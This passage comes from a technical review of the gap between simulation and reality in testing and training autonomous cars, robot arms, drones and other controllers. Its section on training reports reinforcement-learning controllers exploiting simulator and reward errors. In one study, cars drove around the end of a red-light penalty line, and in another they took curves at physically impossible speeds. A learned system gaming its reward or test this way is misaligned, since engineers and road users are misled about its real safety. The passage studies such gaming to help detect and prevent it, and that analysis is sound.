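Simulated and real results can also differ by chance. If a car fails a scenario half the time both in simulation and on the track, the results will differ in half of all pairs of runs, even with a perfect simulator. Repeating each scenario and comparing failure rates helps, but small samples limit this too. In the model-car experiment, if the planner's true failure rates on the hard layout were the same in both settings, a split as uneven as four failures against none would occur about 8% of the time. For the network in the new room, with three failures against none,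 the figure is 10%. Only the network's five false alarms on the hard layout, at 0.8%, are hard to attribute to chance from the counts alone. The evidence that the simulator hid the planner's failures comes partly from the runs with true obstacle positions.

Two runs can also get the same pass/fail result for different reasons. A simulated truck may brake for a pedestrian, while the real truck fails to detect the pedestrian and misses them by luck. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues (*Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*) guard against this in tests of driver-assistance software at Daimler Truck. They count two runs as equivalent only if all the pass/fail results match, including whether the truck gave a warning, braked partially or braked fully. The paths, speeds and headings must also stay within set limits. They derive these limits from the spread between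 repeated runs that had the same results, whereas approval and rating bodies set their own requirements. They call a single matching pair only "plausible", because validation requires repeated runs to account for chance.

### What paired experiments have found

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used simulation to choose tests for a full-size automated car and then re-ran them on a track. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, while 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

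The share of real failures that the simulator would miss also depends on what proportion of scenarios pass in simulation, so it can't be calculated from these percentages alone. If 900 of 1,000 scenarios passed in simulation and 100 failed, then at the same rates about 60 of the passes and 62 of the failures would be unsafe on the track, and the simulator would miss about half of the real failures. With an even split of simulated passes and failures, it would miss about 10%.

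In the lane-keeping study by Riedmaier and colleagues, the real car passed 16 of the 17 scenarios and the simulated car passed 10. So at least six of the seven simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulated and real results matched in either 9 or 11 scenarios. The researchers counted a scenario as passed if at least half of its runs passed. A stricter rule would have failed the real car more often.

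In *Mind the Gap!* (2023), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella compared lane-keeping networks on a small physical car and in a simulated copy of it. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical car.

The stunt-driving study has far more simulated runs than real ones. The J-turn controller's previously reported success rate was 90.11%, measured on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran it in 1,152 simulated trials that varied the weather, the starting condition, and the speed and heading at which the controller moved to the next phase of the turn. It passed 195 (16.9%).

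Some of the failures may be false alarms. In a quarter of the trials, the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, and the controller failed every time. The researchers think the car was probably still settling on its suspension, the part of the simulator they came to distrust. A real car is not dropped onto the road just before a manoeuvre. Without these trials, the pass rate rises to 22.6%.

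A failed J-turn can roll a car over, so the researchers made their two real runs at low speed, where the simulation predicted success. Both runs succeeded, but two successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 78%. The researchers made no real runs where the simulation predicted failure, so they could not measure how often those predictions were false alarms.

The study also shows why simulated and real runs need the same pass criterion. Under the simulator's built-in score, a run passed if the car's final heading was within 25° of the target, even if the car coasted there after the manoeuvre. The researchers required the car to get within 10° during the manoeuvre and to finish without sliding or spinning. The two scores gave different results on 191 trials. The combination of settings with the highest success rate on the built-in score, 54.2%, had no successes on the stricter one.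 Scoring track runs and simulated runs by such different rules would produce many disagreements that had nothing to do with the simulator.

### Choosing between controllers

A simulator with the wrong success rates can still identify the better of two controllers. Suppose five controllers succeed in 20%, 30%, 45%, 62% and 65% of real trials, and in 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated ones. The simulated rates are 15 to 32 points too low, but the order is right. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement:

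ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of controllers and d is the difference between a controller's real and simulated ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The number of controllers matters, because three controllers in random order have a one-in-six chance of matching the real order.

Rank correlation ignores how much two misranked controllers differ in real success. If the simulator swaps the two best controllers in the example, ρ falls to 0.9, and a developer who picks the wrong one loses 3 percentage points of real success. Swapping the controllers at 30% and 45% also gives 0.9, even though they are 15 points apart.

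Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, which introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests for robot arms. For each controller, their measure identifies every other controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest difference in real success rate among those pairs. The score is the average of these differences over all controllers. In the example, swapping the top two controllers gives a score of 1.2 points, while swapping the controllers at 30% and 45% gives 6. SIMPLER places photographs of the real scene behind the simulated objects and tunes the simulated arm to follow commands as the real one does. Its rankings of controllers correlated strongly with the real ones.

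Later work replaces the hand-built scene with a learned world model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team (2025) adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras would show. They checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials of eight controller versions on five tasks, and found that it could predict which versions would do better.

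Those comparisons were between broadly similar controllers, which a simulator's errors may affect in similar ways. When controllers depend on different sensors, their ranking can reverse between simulation and reality. On the model car's hard layout, the planner beat the network in simulation but lost to it in reality, so a developer who used the simulator to choose between them would have picked the worse one.

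### Estimating the error in untested scenarios

Engineers can run paired tests for only a small share of their scenarios, so they need some way to estimate how wrong the simulator is in the rest. One approach is to fit a regression to the errors they have measured. Riedmaier and colleagues modelled the dangerous part of the area metric as

ê = w₀ + w₁·v + w₂·a,

where v is the car's speed, a is its sideways acceleration, and the weights w come from a least-squares fit to the 17 paired scenarios. They then took 62 new scenarios that they had run only in simulation. From the simulated distance to the lane marking, they subtracted the predicted error ê and a margin m, taken from a 95% prediction interval. The car passed only if the remaining distance was above zero.

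For example, if the simulated car stays 0.10 m from the line, with ê = 0.01 m and m = 0.03 m, then 0.06 m remains and the car passes. At a simulated distance of 0.03 m, the car fails, although it would have passed without the correction. In the study, the correction changed only one of the 62 verdicts because the dangerous errors were so small. It did not reduce the simulator's pessimistic bias. The simulated car failed about half of the new scenarios, and some of those failures may well be false alarms.

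The method assumes that the error changes linearly with speed and acceleration, and the paired scenarios left gaps at low values of both. If the error grows sharply beyond a certain speed, 17 points may be too few to show it. Factors the regression leaves out, such as rain or worn lane markings, could also make the margin too small.

Conformal prediction bounds the simulator's error without assuming how that error is distributed. The engineer runs n paired scenarios, records how much further the real car travelled than the simulated one before stopping, and sorts these differences. The 95% bound is the k-th smallest difference, where k is 0.95(n + 1) rounded up. With 19 pairs, k is 19, so the bound is the largest difference. A new scenario's difference is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, so it has a one-in-20 chance of exceeding the bound. If the largest difference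 in the 19 pairs is 0.8 m and the simulated car stops 1.5 m short of a pedestrian in a new scenario, the engineer can expect the real car to stop at least 0.7 m short.

This works for any simulator, though a poor one gives a bound too wide to be useful. It requires the old and new scenarios to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. Pairs from a dry track are not exchangeable with pairs from wet roads, and routine scenarios are not exchangeable with ones a search algorithm chose for their difficulty.

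Lambertenghi and colleagues also point out that the guarantee generally holds on average across test cases, rather than for each one. If 10% of scenarios are wet, a 95% bound could hold in every dry scenario but only half of the wet ones. A small calibration set adds a further risk, because about one in ten sets of 19 pairs gives a 95% bound that holds in less than 89% of future scenarios.

A third approach seeks a bound for every state the system could be in. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start from simple equations of motion f, which engineers use to design a controller, and a detailed simulator f̂ with random noise w. For each state x and command u, they look for a function γ such that

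|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u),

where E is the average over the noise. They sample states densely enough that every possible state lies within a distance ε of a sample. At each one they run every command many times, average the results and fit the smallest function that covers the differences. Then they add one margin for the error in the averages and another for the states between samples. The margin for the averages requires a limit on the variance of the noise. The margin between samples requires Lipschitz continuity, which means that a small change in the state can change the result only by a limited multiple of that amount.

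They tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with an earlier gap function that ignored noise collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while one designed with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs. All the runs started from the same position, so they give little evidence about other starting positions.

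The formal guarantee is less convincing than these runs. The paper reports it as 95.95%, but putting the listed variance limit, margins and 1,000 repetitions into the paper's own formula gives only about 57%. The stated sampling is also hard to reconcile with the 8.7 hours reported for collecting the data. Covering the robot's positions and headings at that density would take at least 4.9 million states, and running each of 441 commands 1,000 times in every state would take about two trillion simulator steps.

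Even a sound guarantee of this kind would cover only the average path. If a robot passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, its average path can go straight through the obstacle. The average path can also be safe when individual runs end in collisions. The bound also limits only the difference between simple equations and a simulator, so it extends to a real robot only if the simulator is already close to reality. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measuring the gap with real data to future work, and nobody could repeat real runs at close to this density.

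### What published studies measure

Most research on the reality gap stops before the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and sorted the 235 studies they selected by what each one measured. A study can appear in more than one row:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| The controller's behaviour or path | 96 |
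| Vehicle movements, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

In the last group, 26 studies reported collision or crash rates, and only 8 of the 235 reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate (how often the automated system had to hand over control).

A study would normally need measurements from at least two rows to trace a sensor error through to a changed verdict. Only 61 studies had them, including nine that covered three rows and three that covered all four. Even these may have measured image quality and collisions, for example, without testing whether one affected the other. The researchers say they cannot tell from their data how many studies established such a link.

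Evidence for many proposed remedies is also limited. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether their method worked. Many others compared sensor data with recordings, a method that has the limits of any open-loop test. No study focused mainly on the car's estimate of its own position, although seven addressed it in some way.

Other researchers can rarely fill these gaps by reanalysing published results. Only seven of the 235 studies reported releasing a dataset, and 188 released no data, code or anything else that would let others count how often tests in simulation and reality led to different verdicts.

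## Training the controller in simulation

Engineers can use a calibrated simulator to train a controller as well as to test it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. A car passing parked vans, for example, might receive a small reward for each metre of progress, a small penalty for harsh braking and a very large penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

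The controller is usually a neural network, and it starts by acting almost at random. The simulator runs many copies of the scenario in parallel, and some randomness is added to the controller's actions so that it tries different things. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict how much reward normally follows each situation. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the training software adjusts the controller to make that action more likely in similar situations. If the action turns out worse, the software makes it less likely. Only the controller goes into the real car, so the critic can use information that the car won't have, such as the exact position of a hidden pedestrian.

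The aim is to find the controller π with the highest expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

### How controllers exploit a simulator's errors

Suppose the simulator overstates the return of controller π by an amount e(π), so that

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π).

Training maximises the controller's score in the simulator, so it favours controllers that drive well but also those that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. An error that affects only extreme manoeuvres might never matter to a cautious human driver, but a controller that tries millions of manoeuvres can find the error and build its whole strategy around it.

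In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving controllers on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they eventually want to use them. Their simulator at first put no limit on grip, so the cars learned to take sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage. The researchers then added a friction limit, so that a car entering a curve too fast runs wide.

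The reward can contain errors too. The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, with a penalty for crossing it. Some cars moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations by one controller in a different simulator and attributed about 16% of them to this manoeuvre. Better tyre or sensor models would not prevent it. The researchers suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction itself while the light is red.

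### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomisation makes some errors harder to exploit by training the controller on many versions of the simulator. Let ξ stand for the simulator's parameters, such as grip, brake delay and sensor noise. At the start of each run, the software draws ξ from a distribution p(ξ), and the objective becomes

J(π) = E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … | π, ξ] ].

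The inner expectation is the average return in one version of the simulator, and the outer one averages that return over all versions. The controller usually doesn't receive ξ as an input, so training has to find behaviour that works across the range. A trick that depends on one exact value of grip gets a low average return, but driving around the red line still works because the line is too short in every version.

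The width of the range matters. In the braking car example, suppose a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead. The delay is still 0.3 s, and the controller must choose its speed without knowing the grip. If the collision penalty is high enough, the controller learns to drive at the fastest speed from which it can still stop in time on the slipperiest simulated road.

| Braking allowed in training (m/s²) | Speed learned | Real dry road (7 m/s²) | Real wet road (5 m/s²) |
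|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5–7.5 | 10.7 m/s | Stops | Hits the pedestrian at 5.1 m/s |
| 4–8 | 8.7 m/s | Stops | Stops |
| 1–8 | 4.6 m/s | Stops | Stops |

With the narrow range, the car is nearly as fast as a dry road safely allows (about 40 km/h), but it is dangerous in rain. The widest range includes ice, so the car passes every van at 17 km/h in all weather. If the ODD excludes ice, that extra caution is unnecessary.

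Even a well-chosen range does not guarantee that the controller will be safe across all of it, because the training objective is an average. If the software draws braking values evenly from 4 to 8 m/s², a car that passes at 9 m/s instead of 8.7 m/s hits the pedestrian in about 9% of the runs in which a pedestrian steps out. If the penalty for collisions is too small, training may settle on the faster speed.

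Sisask and colleagues drew each vehicle's friction coefficient from 0.7 to 1.3, which gives a maximum acceleration between 6.9 and 12.8 m/s². The wet road in the example lies outside that range. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without these factors in training, the cars steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress when the controllers were moved to CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics.

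Engineers who measure a parameter can randomise it over a narrower range in training. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomisation on a pendulum, using a second simulator with a hidden mass and length in place of a real pendulum. Scores were negative, and scores closer to zero were better. A controller trained on a wrong initial guess scored −771. Training at values estimated from ten measured runs raised the score to −344, and fifty runs raised it only to −337. Randomising by up to 50% either side of the estimates then lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. With no measurements, a controller trained on a range that covered all plausible values, including the true ones, scored −749, because learning to handle every pendulum made it mediocre on each.

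This comparison favours measurement because both simulators used the same equations and differed only in two numbers. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when the real system has friction, delays or contacts that the simulator leaves out. Training on the wide ranges may also have been too short.

*AffordSim* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot arm had to put a banana on a plate, with the banana's position varying within a 10 cm range. One model succeeded in three of ten trials after training with the same 10 cm range, five with a 20 cm range and four with a 30 cm range. Training with a range somewhat wider than the real one may therefore help, but the wider ranges also came with more training examples, and differences of one or two trials in ten could easily be chance.

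### Widening the range automatically

A simulator may have dozens of parameters to randomise, and choosing each range by hand takes a lot of trial and error on the real machine. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI. Each physical parameter starts at a single calibrated value. The software repeatedly picks a parameter, sets it to the upper or lower edge of its range and measures how well the controller performs. It moves that edge outwards if the average performance there is above a threshold, and inwards if it is below a second, lower threshold. The ranges grow only as the controller learns to cope with them. By the end, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 49 to 66 mm. The team also randomised friction, delays, sensor noise, lighting and camera positions.

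They first compared controllers on an easier task, in which the hand turned a block to as many as 50 target orientations in a row without dropping it. The scores on the real hand are averages over ten trials.

| Training | Targets reached in simulation | Targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer training at larger scale | 46.7 | 32.0 |

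The first two controllers had the same network and training time, so the gain from 2.7 to 13.3 came from the ranges. The third also had far more computing power.

For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the controller carried them out. In ten trials using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face, the best controller completed a full sequence of 26 face rotations twice and at least half the sequence six times. With cameras alone, the hand completed no full sequences and got halfway in two trials.

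Randomisation made a much clearer difference to the vision network, which estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. When trained without randomised images, the network had an orientation error of 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. Training with randomised images changed these errors to 6.5° and 7.8°.

The hand's controller also had a memory, which reduced the disadvantage of training on a wide range of simulated physics. In simulation, it flipped the cube about 1.6 s faster after some practice than on the first attempt, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory or changed the physics. It apparently inferred from the cube's movements which version of the simulator it was in. This would be harder for the braking car's controller, because the car responds to gentle braking in the same way on wet and dry roads.

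*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that automatic widening adapts only to the parameters people select for randomisation. If the simulator has no parameter for the build-up of brake force, widening will not prepare the controller for it.

### Taking the ranges from experiments

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, based their ranges on measurements. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center jointly developed the controller, which set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils on a tokamak 10,000 times a second. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields for fusion research.

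At the start of each simulated run, the software drew values for the plasma's electrical resistance, its pressure and how strongly the current was concentrated at the centre, within ranges from earlier experiments. The researchers fitted the sensors' delay and noise, and the power supplies' delay and constant offset, to measured data. They also steered the controller away from conditions that they knew the simulator represented badly, by lowering the reward or ending the run with a large penalty. This prevented the controller from exploiting those errors, but the method works only for errors that someone has already found.

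The controller ran on the real tokamak without further training. In the first demonstration, which lasted about a second, the typical error in the plasma current was 0.62 kA, against a target of 5 kA or less. The typical error in the position of the plasma's boundary was 0.75 cm, against a target of 2 cm. Later controllers produced more difficult shapes, and one held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 0.2 s.

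### Correcting the simulator with real runs

A residual model predicts the difference between the simulator's output and real measurements. The simulator then adds the prediction to its own result:

corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + r(state, command).

If a simulated car brakes at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s and the real car brakes at 6.4 m/s², the residual r at that speed is −0.6 m/s². The residual serves the same purpose as the discrepancy term δ in calibration and has the same weakness. For example, residuals from a dry track contain no information about rain.

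In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used residuals to train Swift, a racing drone that flies using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. They first trained the controller in an uncorrected simulator, which took 50 minutes. The drone then flew the real track for about 50 seconds in total while external cameras recorded its exact position. From these flights, the team fitted one residual model for the drone's movements and another for the errors in its estimates of its own position, speed and orientation. They then trained the controller further in the corrected simulator. They did not randomise the drone's dynamics.

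Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, including most of its races against each one, and recorded the fastest race time. In simulated comparisons, a controller trained with domain randomisation could not complete a lap when the dynamics or the sensor errors differed from its basic training conditions, while Swift's method worked in every case. That comparison was uneven because only Swift had real data. The other methods improved when the researchers gave them the same model of sensor errors, but Swift's was still the only one that reliably completed the track.

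This accuracy is limited to a narrow range of conditions. The residuals came from the same track as the races, and the researchers warn that the drone's vision can fail if the lighting or surroundings change. The pilots also had a week to practise on that track, so the contest was reasonably fair, but it provides little evidence about how Swift would fly elsewhere. Drone racing has since moved to outside venues, and *SkyDreamer* (2025) credits a later drone, with a single low-cost camera, with the first champion-level win in a competition organised by outsiders.

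Engineers can also train the controller itself on real data. *Physical AI* describes a project that combined real demonstrations with simulated ones and raised the average success rate on six real robot tasks from 45% to 83%. But real data can be too narrow. Degrave and colleagues considered using records of past tokamak experiments, but doubted that the records were varied enough, and few or none existed for new plasma shapes.

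A large amount of simulated data can sometimes make up for a lack of real data. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot that learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 43.3% of real trials, compared with 46.7% after 100 real demonstrations. With 800 simulated demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 66.7%.

### Learning to drive among copies of itself

A driving controller also needs other road users to practise with. In self-play, the same controller drives all of them, so the traffic improves as the controller does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. One network controlled up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. The software randomised their sizes, handling and destinations, stretched and flipped the maps, and added noise. It also varied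 the rewards, so that some drivers were cautious and others were willing to run red lights. No driver could see another's settings. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and used no recordings of human driving.

The researchers then tested the controller without retraining it in three other simulators, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, and it beat the best previous specialist in each. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They reviewed every collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the controller's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

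They also report an average of more than 3 million km between incidents when the controller drove among copies of itself, compared with about 829,000 km between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The figures are not comparable because the researchers had reduced the random noise and set every simulated driver to put safety first. They acknowledge that all the work took place in simulation.

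Self-play can also produce customs that differ from human ones. Sisask and colleagues, who based their training on GIGAFLOW, staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road marked with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the encounters. Copies of one controller can avoid each other by following any shared custom, but a human on the side road would expect the main-road car to keep going. *SPACeR* (2025) lists this divergence among the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human driving data to the training.

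The Tartu controllers were also much weaker than GIGAFLOW's. On one set of CARLA routes, the better Tartu controller scored 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW's scored 93. The Tartu controllers had about a tenth as many adjustable weights and much less training, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that self-play needs a very large scale or better rewards to work well.

### Physical results in 2026

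Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, lost both of its matches against professionals in April 2025, according to Gizmodo. Between February and April 2026, it won matches under official rules against seven ranked professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26 (Sony AI, *What Happened After the Nature Paper*, 2026). Mukai, Adodin and colleagues measured how each of the robot's joints responds to commands, including the delay, and built this into the simulator they used for reinforcement learning (*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, 2026).

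*MILER* (2026) describes an off-road driving controller that trained for 68 hours on a billion simulated samples and then drove two real vehicles. Each vehicle had to drive a 3 km track three times without human help. The first completed all three rounds in dry daylight. The second, which differed in mass, steering and cameras, drove on a rainy evening and stopped without crashing during the last round because the software predicted an obstacle too cautiously. Six rounds on one track are too few to give a useful failure rate.

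Robot arms and humanoids have done well on single tasks. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports 21 successes in 24 real trials (95% confidence interval 68% to 97%) for robot arms whose controller was trained only in simulation. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid trained to fetch and place a bottle succeeded in nine of ten simulated trials and seven of ten real ones. The drop could be due to chance, since seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from 35% to 93%.

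### Separating the training simulator from the test

High scores in the training simulator are weak evidence that a controller works, because the controller was trained to get them. Akkaya and colleagues tested two comparable robot-hand controllers in simulation, both on manually set ranges. The one trained on those ranges scored 42.5, and the one trained on automatic ranges scored 40.5. But on the real hand, the second controller did about five times as well as the first.

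Testing on scenarios held back from training shows whether the controller works only on the scenarios it trained on. The held-out set should contain whole streets or types of event, because a pedestrian at 12.1 m is hardly a new test for a controller that trained with one at 12 m. After choosing between controllers, the team also needs fresh scenarios to test the chosen one, because its high score may be partly luck. If 20 controllers all have a true success rate of 70% and each gets 50 test runs, the best will score about 82% by luck. *HuGo* (2026) took the three humanoid controllers with the highest simulated success rates on each of two tasks and ran them on a real robot. The best controllers for the two tasks succeeded in 93.3% and 66.7% of 15 real trials, close to their simulated rates. Some of the others did worse than in simulation, mainly because contact forces and the robot's response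 to commands differed from those simulated.

Held-out scenarios from the same simulator share its errors. If every road in training had dry grip, testing on a new street with dry grip will not expose the problem. Testing in a different simulator can reveal a controller's dependence on the first one's physics or rewards, as CARLA did for the Tartu team's steering and red-light tricks. This helps only if the simulators differ in the relevant respect, and they may share maps, physics software or calibration data. For example, GIGAFLOW's training maps came from CARLA, so its CARLA results are less independent than those from nuPlan and Waymax.

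A second simulator can also cause false alarms. In about 84% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The training simulator allowed this, but CARLA counted it as a violation.

Physical runs are the only way to find errors that all the simulators share. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared five robot-arm controllers on the same 45 layouts in simulation and reality. The controllers ranked in the same order in both, but all five scored higher in simulation, so the team needed physical runs to estimate their real success rates.

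Those trials must also be separate from the data used to improve the simulator or controller. A team with 60 real braking runs might use 20 to fit a residual model, 10 to choose between controllers and 30 for the final test. They would divide the runs by day and road surface so that near-identical runs do not end up in different groups. If the car fails the final test and the engineers retrain the controller on those failures, the 30 runs become training data and the next version needs new test runs.

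## Searching for scenarios in which the controller fails

A controller can pass every test its engineers chose and still fail in a scenario they did not think to test. Search methods look for such scenarios automatically, using the results of earlier simulations to choose which scenario to simulate next.

Drawing scenarios at random is the simplest alternative, but it wastes most of the runs. If one concrete scenario in 10,000 ends in a collision, random sampling takes 10,000 runs on average to find the first. At a minute per run, that is about a week of computing, mostly spent on easy cases such as a slow car and a distant pedestrian. Recording only "pass" for each of these runs also doesn't help locate the failures.

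A graded danger score gives that hint. Suppose the braking car travels at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian 12 m ahead. With braking of 7 m/s² it stops 1.9 m short of the pedestrian, and with 6 m/s² it stops 0.7 m short. The car passes both tests, but extrapolating from the two results predicts a collision when braking falls to about 5.5 m/s², close to the true limit of 5.6.

The smallest distance between the car and anyone else is easy to compute, but an ordinary drive past someone on the pavement gets a dangerous score. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, avoids this if engineers calculate it only for paths that cross. Neither score ranks collisions by severity, so a search for the worst crashes also needs a measure such as impact speed.

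### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators because it uses every earlier result to choose the next run:

1. Run a small, well-spread set of scenarios and record the danger score of each.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score μ(x) of any untested scenario x and the uncertainty σ(x) of that prediction. The uncertainty is small near tested scenarios and large far from them.
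3. Use a rule called an acquisition function to pick the next scenario.
4. Run it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

One acquisition function is the probability of improvement, the chance that a scenario will beat the highest score so far, y⁺:

PI(x) = Φ((μ(x) − y⁺)/σ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the score is how far a car strays from the centre of the road, failure begins at 3.5 m and the worst result so far is 3.0 m. Scenario A, close to earlier tests, has a predicted score of 3.1 ± 0.1 m. Scenario B, in an unexplored region, has 2.0 ± 1.5 m. A has an 84% chance of beating 3.0 m and B only 25%, so the rule picks A. But A has almost no chance of reaching 3.5 m, while B has a 16% chance.

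Thompson sampling is less greedy. It draws one curve at random from those that are plausible under the model and tests the scenario where that curve is highest. In this example, it would choose B roughly a quarter of the time.

*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Sathyamangalam Imran and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on a motion planner whose car approaches a slower one on a two-lane highway. The tests varied both cars' speeds and the starting gap. A full grid of 1,331 runs contained 108 failures of two types: the car left the road, or the planner found no path at the start. The searches needed fewer than 100 runs on average to find both types, except that those using the probability of improvement sometimes missed one type within the 150-run limit. This happened in five of ten repeats with one score and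 two of ten with another.

The researchers present this as a large saving over the grid, but they did not compare the search with random sampling. The two types of failure made up 52 and 56 of the grid runs, so random draws would find both after about 37 runs on average, and the experiment doesn't show that the search beats random sampling on this problem. When they added wind, road friction and the car's sideways position, one search took 472 runs to find the rarer type, which random draws from the new grid would find in about 28. That search used only the distance from the centre of the road, which is a poor indicator of whether the planner can find a path. Alternating between two scores, one for each type, worked better.

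### Adaptive stress testing

Bayesian optimisation usually fixes a scenario's parameters before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses disturbances at every step, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian speeding up. It uses reinforcement learning, like the training described earlier, but the learner controls the surroundings and receives a reward when the tested controller fails.

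Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward for disturbance x in state s as

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is how narrowly the system escaped (the miss distance);
- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p is the probability density of that disturbance in normal operation.

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a run that ends in failure earns the bonus R_E plus the log-probability of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the learner first looks for any failure and then for the most probable one.

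For example, suppose a pedestrian's position error follows a normal distribution at each step, and the car fails once the errors add up to four standard deviations. One error of four standard deviations followed by three of zero lowers the log-probability by 4²/2 = 8 from its maximum, while four errors of one standard deviation lower it by only 4 × 1²/2 = 2. The second sequence is about e⁶ ≈ 400 times as probable, so the method favors several ordinary errors over one very large one.

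Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. To find failures, they used a learner based on Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried and returns more often to the promising branches. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In one failure, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was now lower up towards the other. For the remaining 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near mid-air collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

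The researchers also ran the ACAS X prototype alongside the older system, TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They generated 27,000 paths looking for failures of ACAS X alone and another 27,000 looking for failures of TCAS alone. The first search found 28 and the second found 39. These counts are not failure rates, because the search deliberately favors encounters likely to end in failure. Engineers could compare a new release of driving software with the previous one in the same way.

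*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, used less computation than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

### Saving the detailed simulator for the runs that need it

Much recent work uses evolutionary search, which keeps the most dangerous scenarios from each round, mixes their parameters and makes small random changes to produce the next round. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) combined this search with a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. They first ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict when the verdicts would match. During the search, they used the fast simulator for scenarios with a predicted match and the detailed one for the rest.

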